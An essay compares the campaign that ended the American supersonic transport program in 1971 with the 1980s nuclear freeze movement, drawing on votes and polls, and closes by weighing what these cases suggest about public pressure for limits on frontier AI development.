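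William Shurcliff, a physicist in Boston, turned that kind of annoyance into a national campaign. He co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in March 1967 and ran it from home in his spare time. The league had only about 4,000 members, but he sent some 200 newspapers press releases and maps of the "bang zones" under likely flight paths. It is hard to say how many Americans agreed with him, because the evidence of opposition is mainly complaints, campaigns and votes in Congress, not national polls.

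The plane's supporters relied increasingly on the argument that it would provide jobs. The number of scientists and engineers in the aerospace industry fell from 235,000 in 1968 to 145,000 in 1972, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*. The Aerospace Industries Association claimed that 150,000 people would work on the SST directly or indirectly. *Congress and the supersonic transport, 1960-1971* (Bell, 1974) reports that one critic, the economist Wassily Leontief, expected fewer than 3,000 new jobs in the near future. It also reports that when the government sent members of Congress a map of the contracts their states could expect, another critic, the economist George Eads, drew a map showing that all but a few states would pay more in taxes than they got back.

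The prestige argument had also become less alarming. The project's director warned that the American share of the jet market would fall by 15 percentage points if the Europeans succeeded, but opponents replied that the United States would still have 69%. Some people, however, thought cancellation would achieve little. In *The Supersonic Transport*, a Library of Congress study, Chatham and Huddle (1971) pointed out that Britain, France and the Soviet Union were already building such planes, so the choice might only be "whose SST" the world would get.

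The main votes, from Bell and from The Press' *S.S.T. Vote* (1971), show how suddenly Congress changed its mind.

| Date | Chamber | Against the SST | For the SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 1966 | Senate | 31 | 58 |
| October 1967 | Senate | 19 | 54 |
| December 1969 | Senate | 22 | 58 |
| December 1970 | Senate | 52 | 41 |
| December 1970 | House | 174 | 213 |
| March 1971 | House | 217 | 203 |
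| March 1971 | Senate | 51 | 46 |
| May 1971 (attempted revival) | Senate | 58 | 37 |

The first Earth Day and a congressional election fell between the third and fourth votes. Environmentalists raised the SST in many states, and senators who had voted for it had to make statements against it to satisfy their constituents. By the December vote the election was over, but for these senators, voting for the plane would still have meant breaking a recent public promise to their own voters in order to keep an old one of Kennedy's. An aide to Warren Magnuson, a senator from Boeing's home state of Washington, said that Magnuson and his colleague Henry Jackson had cajoled and twisted arms as usual, but that this didn't work on an issue with the whole country watching.

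The House changed for somewhat different reasons. Until 1971 its members could vote on amendments without having their names recorded, and the plane's supporters had used procedural motions to avoid a direct roll call. A reform made the March 1971 vote public. Bell also sent questionnaires to all the representatives who had switched sides, and his survey suggests that the switches nearly cancelled out, with 32 moving against the plane and 31 towards it. New members and people who had missed earlier votes probably did much to change the result. In the Senate, by contrast, 19 had turned against the plane and one in favour.

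Historians disagree about which objection mattered most. Suisman, in *The Great Boomdoggle*, thinks it was sonic booms. Bell found that representatives who had turned against the plane cited cost more often than the environment, and concluded that neither objection would have been enough alone. His evidence on their motives is thin, since only nine of the 32 gave usable answers. They were also writing in early 1974, during an energy crisis, when the expense of an aircraft that burned so much fuel would have come easily to mind. Both accounts can be right if the noise got people's attention and the cost gave conservatives a respectable reason to vote no.

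### Who paid for the SST?

Nixon had carried on with the pledge despite growing opposition, so he is the natural candidate for a reverse audience cost. In 1972 he won 49 states, even though voters who wanted to punish him over the SST could vote for an opponent of the project, George McGovern. But Congress had cancelled the SST 20 months earlier, so they had little left to be angry about, and the election turned on much larger issues, including the Vietnam War. Any lasting penalty was too small to matter, but we can't tell from the result how people would have voted if they had been hearing sonic booms that autumn.

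There is no sign that the legislators who ended the project suffered politically either. TIME's *How the SST Died* describes Hubert Humphrey voting no despite his huge debt to organised labour, which had lobbied for the plane. Five senators lost their seats in the 1972 general election. Margaret Chase Smith and William Spong had opposed the SST, and Caleb Boggs had supported it, so there is no obvious pattern.

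Cancellation also looked better as time passed. Britain and France built 20 Concordes and the Soviet Union built 17 of its own model, all with heavy subsidies, according to Invention & Technology's *The Other SSTs*. Because the foreign programs lost so much money, voters had no reason to blame anyone for losing the race.

### The nuclear freeze

The freeze campaign began by making an existing idea more acceptable. In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop producing and deploying nuclear weapons on its own. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the disarmament researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her 1980 proposal called on both countries to halt the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons.

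Ronald Reagan took office the next year promising to rebuild American military strength. *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* summarises polls in which the public found Jimmy Carter too soft on Moscow and at first preferred Reagan's harder line. The National Academies attribute the freeze movement's rapid growth partly to officials' talk of surviving a nuclear war and the administration's delay in starting arms talks.

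In June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York. That autumn the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, the District of Columbia, and 37 cities and counties, covering about a third of the national electorate. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities. Across five polls in 1983, an average of 72% supported it and 20% opposed it, almost the same as in 1982.

That support depended on the freeze being fair. In a May 1982 CBS News and New York Times poll, a majority supported a freeze, but a majority opposed it if it would leave the Soviet Union somewhat stronger or if either side could cheat without detection. Reagan appealed to the first concern at a press conference in November, when he said the Soviets saw an advantage in a freeze "since they are out ahead" (Christian Science Monitor, *Reagan's remarks and a rebuttal*). According to a briefing in the Reagan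 Library, 70% of Soviet warheads were on launchers less than five years old, so America's older weapons would become obsolete first under a freeze.

Yet after a year of such arguments, support in the standard polls was still 72%. Perhaps people didn't believe Reagan, or perhaps a short question about a mutual freeze didn't bring his objections to mind. The objections seem to have had some effect in California, where he campaigned against the freeze himself and the measure passed with only about 52% of the vote. He also persuaded some people to distrust the movement. In a TIME poll after the referendums, 39% agreed with his unsupported claim that foreign Communists had "duped" its leaders, although most respondents rejected the pace of his military build-up.

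Congress was as divided as the public. In August 1982 the House rejected a freeze by two votes. In December, Congress held up money to produce the MX, a large new missile. *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan* (Cockburn and Ridgeway, 1983) credits the movement with this, calling it the first successful rebellion of its kind. The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 to 149, after adding a clause that would end the freeze if arms reductions didn't follow within a reasonable time. Later that month it voted to release money for testing the MX. Members who voted for both could therefore tell some constituents that they supported the freeze and others that they supported the missile. The Republican Senate rejected the resolution.

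In 1984 the Democrats put the freeze in their platform, and Reagan beat Walter Mondale in 49 states with 59% of the vote. If 72% of voters still favoured the freeze, at least 31% (72 + 59 − 100) must have favoured it and voted for Reagan, which is more than half of his supporters. This figure is rough because the 72% comes from polls of the general public a year earlier, but the freeze decided few votes. Someone could sincerely support it and still care more about the economic recovery, or trust Reagan more to deal with Moscow.

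### Did the movement change Reagan's policy?

By November 1984 Reagan spoke differently about nuclear weapons than he had in 1981. Wittner argues that the freeze movement was largely responsible, and that its defeat was therefore only superficial. The timing and officials' recollections lend this some support. Senators and representatives introduced freeze resolutions on 10 March 1982. On 17 April Reagan said in a radio address that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters that he was with them. Robert McFarlane, later his national security adviser, said that the administration had seen the freeze as a serious threat to its missile programme in Congress and possibly to Reagan's re-election in 1984.

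The best evidence comes from private conversation, where Reagan had no audience to please. According to his secretary of state, George Shultz, Reagan said in the autumn of 1983 that if "arms control remains an issue", perhaps he should propose to the Soviet leader that they eliminate all nuclear weapons. Reagan seems to have been thinking about public pressure, though he could also have been thinking about the danger of war.

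Jeffrey Knopf's *Domestic Society and International Cooperation* (1998) also finds that protest affected American arms control policy, and that Congress was an important channel for that influence. Moderate Democrats who voted for the MX missile in 1983 were promised a more flexible position in arms talks in return. Miller's *The Freeze Debate Heats Up* had predicted in the spring of 1982 that the movement could push the administration into talks on strategic weapons before it was ready. Those talks began that June.

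Sceptics can explain the same changes without the movement. Reagan had long said that he would negotiate once the United States had rearmed, and he seems to have disliked nuclear weapons more than his advisers realised. Allied governments in Europe, which faced protests of their own, were pressing him to talk. If public pressure had forced Reagan to sign agreements, he should have signed them when the pressure was greatest, but the most important ones came after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985, when the movement was already shrinking.

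Wittner answers that the movement also influenced Gorbachev, who met its leaders and said his thinking had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. But Gorbachev said this to the *Washington Post*, whose readers he was trying to win over, and a weak Soviet economy gave him other reasons to want the arms race to end. The movement probably changed Reagan's language and brought talks forward, but it is much harder to credit it with the treaties, or with the end of nuclear testing in the early 1990s, when the Cold War was over.

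Even the smaller effect matters for a leader's incentives. Reagan moved far enough to reassure worried voters without accepting the freeze, and he could describe arms reductions as the reward for his build-up. So his landslide can't show that voters would have tolerated four more years of his 1981 policy and language.

### Why one campaign won and the other didn't

The freeze failed to pass despite 72% support and a million people in the streets, while a campaign that began with a few thousand newsletter readers stopped the SST. The conditions that let public opinion constrain a leader explain only part of this difference.

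The nuclear freeze looks like the stronger example of public preference for a halt until the rival is taken into account. Americans wanted a halt that the Soviet Union would share, and many changed their minds if the Soviets might gain. Opponents of the American supersonic airliner (SST) won even though they asked for a halt by one side only, when Concorde was already flying. People could accept losing that race because it meant buying some planes from Europe.

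Neither issue mattered much to voters by the time of a presidential election, and neither president suffered at the polls. But the campaign against the SST didn't need most voters to care. A senator from a state with no large contracts had little to lose by voting no, so a few determined constituents could be enough to change the vote. Reagan had staked his reputation on rebuilding American strength, so making him accept the freeze would have taken far more pressure.

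Voters could also see more easily what their representatives had done about the SST. Congress either funded the plane or didn't, and after the House changed its rules, each member's vote was recorded by name. Reagan blurred the corresponding choice on nuclear weapons by proposing reductions, which he presented as better than a freeze. Someone who wanted fewer missiles might reasonably have thought he was offering more than the freeze movement.

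Opponents of the SST could find alternative candidates in many separate Senate and House races. Freeze supporters who wanted a different president had only Mondale, and had to accept his position on taxes as well.

The biggest difference between the two cases was who had to agree. The SST needed new money from both chambers of Congress, so a majority in either could hold it up, whereas a freeze needed the president's agreement and then Moscow's. Reagan could refuse a freeze whatever the public and elites thought. The Chicago Council on Foreign Relations' *1982 Chicago Council Survey* (1983), which interviewed 1,547 adults and 341 leaders in government, business, the media and other fields, found that the leaders were closer to the public than to Reagan on arms control.

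### How far the comparison carries over to AI

The SST program ended when the government stopped paying for it. Bugos (1976), in *The U.S. Supersonic Transport Program 1961-1971*, notes that private industry never agreed to finance the plane on its own, even when the government offered to cover 75% of the cost and later 90%. AI companies raise their own money, so Congress can't stop them by refusing to fund them. It would have to pass a law restricting them, which the president could veto. A limit on frontier AI is therefore more like the freeze, although the freeze at least concerned weapons that the government itself was buying.

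Foreign competition in AI also differs from competition in the two earlier cases. Concorde took more than six years from its announcement to its first flight, which gave American critics time to organise and officials time to conclude that it was no great threat. AI companies release new models every few months, and many Americans already think China is ahead. Losing the lead in AI might not be as harmless as losing the lead in supersonic airliners. In the nuclear arms race, each side could already destroy the other, so a few hundred extra warheads added little. But an advantage in AI might grow, if a country can use its best systems to build better ones.

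Cheating would also be harder to detect. In the 1980s, Americans could count missile silos and submarines by satellite, and they still worried about Soviet violations. Satellite photographs of a data centre can't show whether the computers inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions.
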